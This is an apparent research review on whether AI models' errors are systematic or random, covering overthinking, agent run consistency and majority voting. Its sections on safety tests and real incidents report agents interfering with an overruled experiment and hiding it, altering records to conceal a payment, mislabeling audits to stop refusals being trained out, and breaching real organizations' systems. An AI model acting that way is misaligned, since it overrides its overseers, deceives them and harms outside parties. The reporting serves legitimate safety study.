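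Hägele and colleagues think that larger reasoning budgets help models backtrack and correct errors, and that this works a little like averaging several attempts. They looked for signs of this by counting the word "Wait" in Qwen3's reasoning, but the mixed results on GPQA and MMLU were inconclusive. A model can write "Wait" when it catches a mistake or when it needlessly doubts a correct step, and the team suggests the positive relation on MMLU might reflect overcautious self-review. They also cite Feng and colleagues, who found that removing failed branches from a model's reasoning improved accuracy, so models still seem to correct their own errors poorly.

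When total error and the variance share both fall, variance shrinks by a larger factor than bias, so the remaining errors are more consistent, which is not necessarily an improvement. This can happen if a larger reasoning budget mostly helps on questions that a model already answered correctly in some attempts, and not on those it always gets wrong. On GPQA, more reasoning reduced the number of errors and, in most of the models, made them slightly more systematic.

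According to the same study, earlier work on overthinking had not separated systematic errors from inconsistent ones. Most of the studies that followed in 2026 did not either.

### Models that abandon a correct answer

Several of the 2026 studies follow a model's answer through a single chain of reasoning. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut each chain at every line break and made the model answer immediately from what it had written so far. They call it harmful overthinking if the model had the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one, and verbose overthinking if it kept the right answer but wrote more than it needed to.

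Harmful overthinking was common in both text-only models tested. The "best possible" accuracy in the table comes from stopping each reasoning chain at its first correct answer, which requires knowing the answer key.

| Model and test | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with normal reasoning | Best possible accuracy | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
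| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random among four options at ten separate points will pick the right one at least once 94% of the time, and Qwen3's chains on GPQA had about 125 steps. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should make harmful overthinking more common on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. In their tests with images, the rate was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 24% on open ones. The two formats used different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive. Luck explains much less of the AIME result, since the answers there range from 0 to 999, but AIME is a small test.

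Stopping the reasoning early, once the answer had stayed the same for five steps, lowered average accuracy in the image tests from 66.5% to 64.3% and raised harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%. Some chains of reasoning had apparently reached the right answer, switched to a wrong one, and would have returned to the right one if they had continued.

Variance here means differences between the final answers of separate attempts, so changing an answer within one attempt does not count. If a model first reaches the right answer but then reasons its way to the same wrong one every time, its error is entirely bias. To test whether this happens, researchers could restart the model many times from the point where it first has the right answer and see whether the continuations end in the same wrong answer, several different ones, or mostly the right one.

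Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, read 80 cases in which a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 went from a correct answer to a wrong one on AIME. In 67.5% of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, for example, it found the correct answer, 220, then wrote that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In another 20%, it tried a second method and made a mistake. In the rest, its reasoning became repetitive or unfocused.

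The study ran the models at temperature 0, which nearly eliminates differences between attempts, so it cannot separate bias from variance. The overall drop in accuracy was also small. Accuracy on the 60 AIME problems was 55.8% at 12,000 tokens and 54.9% at 16,000, a difference of about half a problem. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell from a peak of 55.6% to 53.1%, or about five questions. The study reports 83 changes from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right at the largest AIME budget, which is hard to reconcile with such a small net loss.

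*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found larger losses in six open models, including GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen3 models. Accuracy at the end of the reasoning was 5.64 to 13.40 percentage points below the highest accuracy measured before that point. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements overstates the true peak, so the real losses are probably smaller. Models that wrote more unnecessary reasoning did not necessarily lose more accuracy.

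Other research finds that models mostly keep their first answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Kang and colleagues in which self-reflection during reasoning mostly confirmed the first answer and rarely changed the final one. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that reasoning can preserve an initial mistake, and that reasoning models' wrong answers were more concentrated on the same option. This is evidence of bias, but it is compatible with harmful overthinking, since a model can confirm its first answer on most questions and still abandon a correct one on a fifth of them.

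### Reasoning effort in newer models

There is little evidence that higher effort settings make models released after the summer of 2025 perform worse. *FutureSim* (2026), which has AI agents forecast real events, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at all five of its effort settings. Accuracy rose with effort up to the second-highest setting and did not improve further at the highest.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on choices that arise during long tasks, where the right option depends on how the later work turns out. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. With about 1,000 responses per setting, both differences could be due to chance. Both models reasoned longest, and were wrong most often, on the choices that depended on the most later work. Because assigning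 more reasoning had almost no effect on accuracy, the correlation across questions between longer reasoning and errors came from difficulty, at least on this test.

*Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, let models take more steps as agents instead of just reasoning for longer. The largest step budget raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 16.7% to 41.2% and GPT-5.2's from 17.9% to 40.1%, though GPT-5.2 had already reached 39.3% with the middle budget. A few models did slightly worse with the largest budget than with the middle one, with the biggest drop being 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

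These three studies compare accuracy across settings but don't split the errors into bias and variance, so it remains untested whether larger reasoning budgets still lower the variance share in newer models. Repeating the GPQA experiment would mainly require 30 or more samples per question at each effort setting, since the settings already exist.

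## AI agents run repeatedly on the same task

An agent acts as well as reasons, so researchers can measure the length of an attempt by counting its actions. Hägele and colleagues did this for coding agents and again found that variance made up more of the error on longer tasks.

### Coding agents

The team ran each model 30 times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, limiting each run to 250 messages and one hour. The agents alternated between reasoning and commands in a command-line environment without special tools. The team scored the runs by coverage error, which is based on individual unit tests.

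The team grouped the tasks by their average number of actions and found that the variance share rose with that number. The share started lowest and rose most steeply for o3-mini, while it started higher and rose less for o4-mini. The paper shows these shares only in graphs. The trends were similar when the team counted tokens instead of actions.

Tasks with more actions were also harder and had a higher coverage error. But o3-mini completely solved more tasks where it took more actions. Hägele and colleagues note that it performed badly overall and seemed to do better when it engaged more with a task. This may help explain its low starting point and steep rise. If o3-mini gave up early on some tasks in every run, the tests for the missing fix would fail every time, and the error on those tasks would be pure bias.

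The team also split each task's runs at the median number of actions. As on GPQA, the variance share was clearly higher in the longer half, although long and short runs solved a similar number of tasks. A unit test can only pass or fail, so none of this gap comes from variation among wrong answers. Instead, when a long run failed a test, another long run was fairly likely to pass it, which was less common among short runs.

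A few destructive runs can strongly affect this result. Suppose a task has 100 unit tests. One checks the reported issue, and the other 99 already pass and must keep passing. The agent runs 30 times and never fixes the issue. If every run leaves the other 99 tests passing, the variance share is 0. If one run leaves a syntax error that makes all 100 tests fail, the share rises to 0.74, even though every run still fails the task. Longer runs usually involve more edits, which create more chances to break something. Computing the share separately for the tests that check the fix would show how much of the trend comes from breakage.

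The scoring of unfinished runs hides some of this damage. Runs that hit the message or time limit all get the test results from before the agent began, so the score omits whatever the agent broke before the cutoff. This lowers the variance share on a task if nearly all long runs hit the limit, but adds variance if only some do and the rest succeed. The effect on the median split therefore depends on how many runs hit the limit, and on which tasks.

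Most failures on SWE-bench can still be consistent when the variance share is rising. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, two other coding agents had variance shares of at most 0.35 when scored on whole tasks.

### Consistency of outcomes and actions

SWE-bench scores don't reflect how an agent reached its result. Rabanser and colleagues measured the consistency of agents' outcomes and actions by running them five times per task on two benchmarks, GAIA and a simulation of airline customer service called τ-bench. The first version of their study appeared in February 2026. A later version, for the International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It also corrects an error in an earlier version's calculation of outcome consistency.

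A task's outcome consistency score is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the agent's pass rate on that task. With five runs, the score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true score of 0 but would average 0.2, because five runs often come out lopsided by chance.

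For action types, the team compares how often each kind of action occurs in two runs. If $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of frequencies and $m$ is their average, the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)$$

With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for runs that share no action types. For action order, the team counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's list of actions into the other's, then divides by the length of the longer list. Each consistency score is 1 minus the average difference over all pairs of runs. If one run searches, opens a file, then calculates, and another opens the file, searches, then calculates, the score is 1 for types and 0.33 for order.

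Agents scored much higher on types than on order, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern. They take it as a sign that agents reliably select similar actions but lack stable plans. However, the score for types can never be lower than the score for order. If the longer of two runs has $n$ actions and it takes $d$ changes to match them, the runs share at least $n-d$ actions. The frequencies of action types in the two runs can then differ by at most $d/n$, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is also at most $d/n$. So only the size of the gap is informative, and some of it may come from steps whose order doesn't matter.

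| | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 165 questions that require web browsing, files and calculation | 26 airline requests |
| Effect on average outcome consistency if one task goes from five successes to four | −0.004 | −0.025 |
| Change in overall reliability over 24 months of releases | Barely any | Moderate gain |
| Consistency compared with the other benchmark | Generally lower, especially in cost and number of steps | Generally higher |

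The team's main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The team defined reliability as the average of three scores, only one of which measures consistency between runs. The other two measure how well agents cope with changed conditions and how well they predict their own success. The agents' confidence estimates became noticeably more accurate, but their consistency improved little. Outcome consistency remained low even in the newest models, so an agent that could solve a task often failed it on another run.

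The settings may hide some progress in consistency. The team set the temperature to zero to remove most of the randomness, but reasoning models do not offer this setting and ran with their defaults. Several of the newer models are reasoning models, so their runs probably included more randomness than those of the older models. The team also dropped 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, which other researchers had found to be faulty. This raised accuracy for all agents but did not reliably raise consistency, which makes sense because an agent can fail a faulty task very consistently.

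On GAIA, some models became more consistent on harder questions, probably because they nearly always failed them, while others became less consistent. These runs could also be used to test whether the variance share still rises with the number of actions in 2026 models, which has not been done. Five runs per task is a small sample, but the standard correction for squared error still makes the variance estimate correct on average.

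### A proposal about three causes

According to a LessWrong proposal responding to the study by Hägele and colleagues, agents' inconsistent failures have at least three causes. An agent may read something important early on that no longer influences its decisions thousands of tokens later. For example, a coding agent reads a description of a feature, works through many smaller requirements, and then builds something that does not solve the original problem. An agent may also never get the information it needs, even though one question or command would have been enough. Or it may consider everything relevant and still choose wrongly because training left its values miscalibrated for that kind of situation.

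| Suspected cause | Proposed test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing early information | Repeat the information just before the decision | The agent corrects its behavior |
| Failing to seek information | Offer a tool or prompt for requesting more information | The agent uses it and avoids the harm |
| Miscalibrated values | Try both remedies | The failure persists |

The proposal predicts that lost information is the most common cause and becomes more common as tasks get longer, while the other two stay roughly constant. This would explain why the variance share rises with the number of actions. But the proposal only suggests these tests and reports no results from them.

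The tests would also need changes before they could explain variance. All three causes can produce the same failure in every run. An agent that never checks whether a file is in use will delete it every time, and that error is bias. Researchers would therefore have to repeat each task many times with and without the remedy, and compare the variance as well as the failure rate. The first test has another weakness. A reminder adds emphasis as well as information, so an agent that had not forgotten anything might still behave better after one. The last category includes every failure that neither remedy fixes, so an agent that misread the evidence would count as having bad values.

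### Misconduct in safety tests

Researchers who study misconduct by agents have begun to report how often it recurs. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models from six companies in simulated workplaces. In the main scenarios, they ran each model 20 times, with a second model simulating the people and computer systems. GPT-5.5 classified what happened in each run.

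In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, and the project lead has overruled the objection. As the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without authorization in 19 of 20 runs. It hid this from the team in 11 of them and disclosed it in the other eight. Its methods varied from run to run, but they served the same aim of stopping the experiment or making it ineffective. These runs would therefore score as inconsistent on action order but highly consistent on outcomes.

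In another scenario, a model's repeated behavior can be explained without assuming it has an aim of its own. A company founder asks the agent for help with paperwork that would conceal a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs, as the founder requested. GPT-5.5 did so in 13 runs. It also refused to continue in some runs, and in others it warned the people the founder was misleading. GPT-5.5's behavior varied so much that no single aim is apparent across its runs.

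If each run either contains the misconduct or does not, the variance share is the fraction of runs without it.

| Conduct counted as the error | Model | Runs with the conduct | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorized interference | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 0.05 |
| Hidden interference only | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 0.45 |
| Any unauthorized interference | GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 0.65 |
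| Altering records to hide a payment | DeepSeek V4 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Altering records to hide a payment | GPT-5.5 | 13 of 20 | 0.35 |
| Sending confidential information outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 20 | 0.85 |

The first two rows describe the same 20 runs. Gemini's misconduct looks almost entirely systematic if any interference counts as an error, but nearly half random if only secret interference does. The estimates are also rough, because a count of 3 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%, and some of the variation between runs comes from the model that simulates the agent's surroundings.

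The strongest evidence of an aim comes from an experiment that varied the stated consequence of a label. An auditing agent tested another model, then had to label whether that model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label for a refusal was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10, and GPT-5.4 in none. When told instead that the label "compliant" would discourage refusals, none of the three models mislabeled anything in 30 total runs.

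Random mistakes would not depend on the consequence in this way. Lynch and colleagues found the same effect in simpler tests where a model only read a transcript and labeled it. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls under the first consequence and in 3.3% under the reversed one. Its accuracy under the first consequence was at most 25.6%, so its variance share was at most 0.26. With a stricter definition of compliance, however, Opus 4.8 chose the correct label in 92.2% of calls, even under the first consequence. The aim was recognizable across runs, but its effect on behavior depended heavily on the instructions.

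These counts show that the conduct recurs in particular scenarios, not how common it is in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would produce misconduct and refined them against particular models, so the rates can't be used to rank the models either. Some runs may also reflect how a model behaves when it suspects a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation, although hidden interference was only slightly more common in those runs (7 of 12) than in the others (4 of 8).

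In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried and failed to reveal confidential information, then steered a hesitant employee toward revealing it. The researchers saw similar behavior from other models, but there is no count of how often it recurs across repeated runs. They had no reliable way to detect it automatically because it consisted of many messages that each seemed reasonable.

### Real incidents

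Counts from repeated runs are rare outside simulations. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models were taking part in security exercises and had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and examined the first three in depth.

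The four incidents involved seven runs. Three of the incidents were single runs, each with a different model. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs of one exercise. The company's name resembled that of the exercise's fictional target. Four runs with the same target suggest a repeatable error, but estimating its frequency would also require the number of runs of that exercise in which Opus 4.7 did not attack the company.

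Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise in any of the runs, which each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The conduct in each run therefore served a recognizable aim, the one the models had been given. Anthropic attributes the harm to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. This judgment is harsher than the company's view in July, when it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures.

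Anthropic simulated the exercise from the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, to test whether the behavior would recur. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. If each run is scored as pass or fail, the variance share of error is about 0.2 for Mythos 5 and 0.7 for the newer models, whose share is higher because they fail less often. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

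Anthropic also restarted the original runs from chosen points. In its original run, an internal research model had stopped its attack after recognizing the name of a real company. When restarted from that point, it stopped within 10 actions in only 5.5% of reruns. The original run alone would have given much too favorable an impression of the model's restraint.

How worrying the 5.5% is depends on whether the model's successive decisions are independent. If the model had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in every further stretch of 10 actions, it would stop within 130 actions more than half the time. If its decisions were closely correlated, a run that had not stopped early might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is true. Rerunning a single stretch cannot settle this, but longer reruns could, because they would show whether the chance of stopping stays the same as a run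 continues.

In another set of reruns, which resembles the first test in the three-cause proposal, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed targets. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the most recent message, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. This quick decline is consistent with agents losing track of earlier information, but because the original instructions had not specified which systems were allowed, the reminder added a rule rather than restoring a forgotten one. Anthropic suspects that the model's continued activity created momentum that overrode the instruction.

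Most other incidents are known from a single run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test and the model took unauthorized actions. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The error in a single run cannot be split into bias and variance, because it always looks like bias, whether the agent would repeat it every time or once in a thousand runs. Even rerunning the agent in a faithful reconstruction would leave some doubt, because it may behave differently there than it did in the original situation.

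## Majority voting and repeated wrong answers

If a model's errors are mostly variance, combining several of its answers should remove most of the error. Let $B$ be the bias and $V$ the variance of single answers under squared error. The average of $E$ independent answers has the same long-run mean as a single answer, so its bias is still $B$. Its variance is only $V/E$, because independent deviations partly cancel out. This gives

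$$\text{error}=B+\frac{V}{E},\qquad \text{variance share}=\frac{V/E}{B+V/E}=\frac{V}{V+EB}$$

With a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, a single answer has an error of 0.4 and a variance share of 0.75. Averaging 10 answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error to 0.13, and the variance share falls to about 0.23. Averaging more answers cannot bring the error below 0.1. The variance share of a single answer is therefore the largest fraction of its squared error that averaging can remove.

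Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, with each answer giving a probability for every option. They averaged the answers in groups of $E$, with $E$ up to 32, and compared 10 non-overlapping groups of each size. As expected, the Brier variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ while the bias stayed the same, so variance made up a smaller share of the error. Any model whose answers are independent would produce this result, so it is mainly a check on the method.

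Under the KL measure, the bias fell slightly as the groups grew, which the team attributes to the smoothing constant. The team also averaged the probabilities, which probably contributed, because the KL bias stays fixed only if one averages their logarithms. Suppose a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 10% in half of its answers and 50% in the other half. The normalized geometric mean for single answers is 25%, but the average of a large group is 30%, so the KL bias falls from 1.39 to 1.20 without any smoothing.

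Hägele and colleagues call this averaging "ensembling" and warn that it is impractical for agents that act in the world, because an agent usually cannot return to the earlier state and try again. An agent can compare several proposed commands before running one, but after it sends an email, it can no longer average over other versions. They expect other kinds of error correction to lower the variance share in a similar way.

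### Votes that add errors

Unlike averaging, majority voting returns the most common answer and discards the rest. Researchers call voting among one model's samples self-consistency, and the parallel thinking described earlier is an example. In the worked example, the model picks A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, and B is correct. Averaging lowers the Brier error from 1.60 toward 1.04, but a large vote almost always returns A, which raises the error toward 2. Voting removes the variance here, but it also removes the occasional correct answers, so the bias grows.

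Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often majority voting makes a correct answer less likely. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models without reasoning training, and drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. A majority vote over 64 samples was less likely to be correct than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting greatly improved accuracy on a minority of questions.

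Many of the losses must have been small, since a model that answers a question correctly 3% of the time can lose at most 3 percentage points on it. Both models are also weak on this test, where random guessing scores 25%, so voting would probably harm a stronger model on fewer questions. But strong agreement was not a reliable sign of a correct answer. When at least 75% of a model's samples agreed, their answer was correct on only 52.5% of the questions for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

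When a majority vote is wrong, the correct answer may not be among the sampled answers at all. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions 16 times each, and the majority answer was right in 78.4% of cases. When it was wrong, at least one of the 16 answers was correct 43% of the time. In the other 57% of failed votes, no method of choosing among the answers could have selected a correct one.

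### Wrong answers that recur

In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao examined how wrong answers are distributed when the majority answer is wrong. They drew 20 samples per question on GPQA-Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. For each question with a wrong majority answer, they calculated what fraction of the wrong samples gave the most popular wrong answer. This fraction was higher than an even spread would produce, and on many questions it was 1, meaning that all the wrong samples agreed. Wrong answers were more concentrated in larger models and in reasoning-oriented ones.

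Small samples explain some of this concentration. If a model answers a four-option question 20 times by guessing at random, about 15 answers are wrong, and the most common wrong option gets nearly half of those, more than the third it would get in an even split. Chance can't explain the many questions on which all the wrong samples agree, but faulty answer keys could explain some of them. Faulty keys may also contribute to the trend with model size, since they cause a larger share of a more accurate model's failures.

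Shen and Yao also tested whether reasoning corrects a model's first answer. They made each model answer immediately, then had it reason about the same question. The DetectBench questions in the table below are about implicit clues in a text, and the MuSR questions are about long stories. The last column is calculated from the models' accuracy after reasoning, assuming that both sets of figures describe the same answers.

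| Model | Test | Wrong before reasoning | Of these, same wrong answer after reasoning | Repeated errors as a share of all final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 52.3% | 26.2% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | DetectBench | 43.5% | 35.5% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | MuSR | 42.0% | 61.9% | 65% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MMLU-Pro | 41.4% | 32.4% | 58% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | DetectBench | 39.1% | 34.9% | not available |
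| Qwen3-Next-80B | MuSR | 37.5% | 58.7% | 65% |

On MMLU-Pro and DetectBench, the models changed most of their initial wrong answers after reasoning, either to the correct answer or to a different wrong one. Still, about half or more of their final errors repeated the wrong answer they had given before reasoning. The high figures for MuSR are partly coincidence, because some of its questions have only three options, and two unrelated errors on such a question match half the time. The comparison also uses only one answer before reasoning and one after, so it doesn't measure how much either would vary over many samples.

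Repeating an entire vote can produce the same error. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested models by having each generate many candidate plans for a workflow (a sequence of tool calls) and selecting the most common plan. On 24 of the 25 tasks where Qwen3.5-9B's winning plan was wrong, the same plan won again in an independent run. A different way of generating the plans led to the same wrong winner on 14 of 15 tasks for Qwen3.5-9B, but on only 5 of 22 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's errors therefore depended on how the plans were generated, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5's error about the car wash depended on the prompt.

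### The truth margin

Whether voting helps on a question depends on what Shen and Yao call the truth margin. If $p$ is the probability that a sample is correct, and $k$ is the share of wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer, the margin is

$$\Delta=p-k(1-p)$$

The margin is the expected vote share of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival. As votes are added, the correct answer becomes increasingly certain to win if the margin is positive and to lose if it is negative. Shen and Yao prove that when two answers' expected vote shares differ by $\Delta$, the probability that the less popular one gets more of the $n$ votes is at most $e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$. Drawing more samples from the same model doesn't change the expected vote shares, so it can't make a negative margin positive.

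Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and 90% of its wrong answers are the same. The correct answer then gets 40% of the votes and the most common wrong answer gets 54%, so the margin is −0.14. A single attempt succeeds 40% of the time, but a vote over 20 attempts succeeds only about a quarter of the time, and a vote over 100 attempts about 7% of the time. If the wrong answers were instead spread evenly over three options, the margin would be +0.2, and voting would help even though the model's accuracy was the same.

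The KL variance share in the first case is still high, at about 0.77 by the shortcut for letter answers, (1 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.4). The Brier share is about 0.45. A vote would raise the error rate from 60% toward 100%, though someone who knew only the KL share might expect it to remove three quarters of the errors.

The truth margin and the KL share are closely related. When the modal answer is wrong, subtracting the shortcut from 1 gives

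$$1-\text{KL variance share}\approx\frac{p_{\text{mode}}-p_{\text{correct}}}{1-p_{\text{correct}}}=\frac{-\Delta}{1-p}$$

For letter answers, the KL bias is proportional to the size of the negative margin. If the margin is positive, the KL bias is close to zero. In the example, the bias share is 0.14/0.6, or 0.23. Even a bias this small makes large votes fail, because their outcome depends only on the sign of the margin. On a single question, a KL share clearly below 1 therefore means that voting makes the model's answers worse, unless two answers are almost equally common.

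### Failures on particular inputs

Even very rare failures can have a systematic cause. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers. They tested three small models and took a majority vote for each version. On several templates, one value of one variable accounted for most of the failures.

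| Model | Value involved | Share of the template's failures | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 cup of water in a ratio of sugar to water | 86% | Converts cups into teaspoons unnecessarily |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 2/7 of the golf balls are blue | 82% | Calculates 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | An area of 35 | 81% | Multiplies 35 by 43 incorrectly |

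The models repeated these mistakes across attempts at the same problem. The failures also became more concentrated as the researchers pooled more votes per problem, up to 24 for one model. Voting should have this effect, because it filters out mistakes that appear in only a few samples and keeps those that most samples share. It therefore selects for bias, so the results do not show how much of the models' error was bias before voting.

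The failures were also more concentrated on some templates than on others. On the templates where Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rarely failed, most of the failures usually involved a few values. But on one template where it failed on 2.6% of versions after a majority vote over 16 answers, the failures were spread much more evenly over the values.

The split between bias and variance again depends on what the researcher holds constant, as it does with changes of prompt. If the numbers change from attempt to attempt, a failure that occurs only with the fraction 2/7 looks random. When every attempt uses 2/7, the same failure may recur on most attempts and count mainly as bias.

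### Errors shared between models

Voting among different models can help if they make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices would have matched 33% of the time. In a second dataset with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

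Newer studies have found similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. The vote scored lower partly because it gave weaker models the same weight as the best one, and not only because the models shared errors.

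Bahuguna cites a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions, each worded in several ways with the same meaning. The models answered about nine in ten questions correctly. About 60% of their errors were on questions with a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and 77.7% of those errors were identical in every version, so nearly half of all errors did not change with the wording. The models also shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

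Models can agree on a wrong answer because they are alike or because the question leads many models to that answer. Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They ran 38 models five times on each question from ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question drew models to particular wrong answers, then calculated how much more the pair agreed than this estimate predicted. This excess is 0 when the pair agrees only as much as predicted and 1 when it agrees as much as possible.

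The average excess was 0.167 for the pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns, as measured with a file-compression program, and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. Shared errors are therefore partly due to similarity between models, but the excess is small enough to suggest that the questions play a large role. However, if all 38 models learned the same misconception from their training data, the correction would wrongly attribute the resulting errors to the question.

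*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of extra votes. If $\gamma$ is the correlation between any two votes, the vote share of $n$ voters varies as much as that of a smaller number of independent voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

This number cannot exceed $1/\gamma$. For repeated attempts by one model, $\gamma$ is the intraclass correlation across questions. Mustahsan and colleagues measured 0.774 for GPT-5 on GAIA level 1, so even unlimited attempts there would count as only 1.3 independent ones. The same formula applies to averages of forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, so the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because even good forecasters all err in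 the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

However, correlation alone does not make a vote fail. *Odds Law* also proves that, for questions with two possible answers, the majority vote converges on the truth as the number of voters grows if voters are right more than half the time in every situation. A vote fails in situations where most voters tend to be wrong, no matter how many voters there are. For a single model, these situations are the questions with a negative truth margin.

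A vote among different models can be more accurate than a vote among samples from one model. Shen and Yao compared the two on questions where Qwen3-8B had changed its answer while reasoning. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which tests combining facts from several documents, a vote among three other models was right on 53.9% of these questions, while a vote among three new samples from Qwen3-8B was right on 19.2%. On MuSR, the gap was only 55.8% to 51.2%. Some of the other models were much larger than Qwen3-8B, so the mixed group's advantage may come from better answers as well as from different errors. Adding two more models to that group brought no improvement.

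### High variance and repeated errors in one model

A model can have a high variance share and still repeat its errors, because Hägele and colleagues measure variance share across all questions in a group, while Shen and Yao measure the concentration of errors only on questions where the majority answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with single letters. On 80 of them, it is right 70% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. On the other 20, it is right 10% of the time, gives one wrong answer 85% of the time, and gives another the remaining 5%.

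| | 80 easier questions | 20 harder questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 70% | 10% | 58% |
| Accuracy of a very large vote | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| KL variance share | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Brier variance share | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

When error is measured with KL divergence, most of the error on the whole test is variance, even though 94% of the wrong answers to the harder questions are the same. Majority voting raises accuracy from 58% to 80%, and all the remaining error is bias. A developer who already uses voting would therefore see failures that are more consistent than they would expect from the variance share of single answers.

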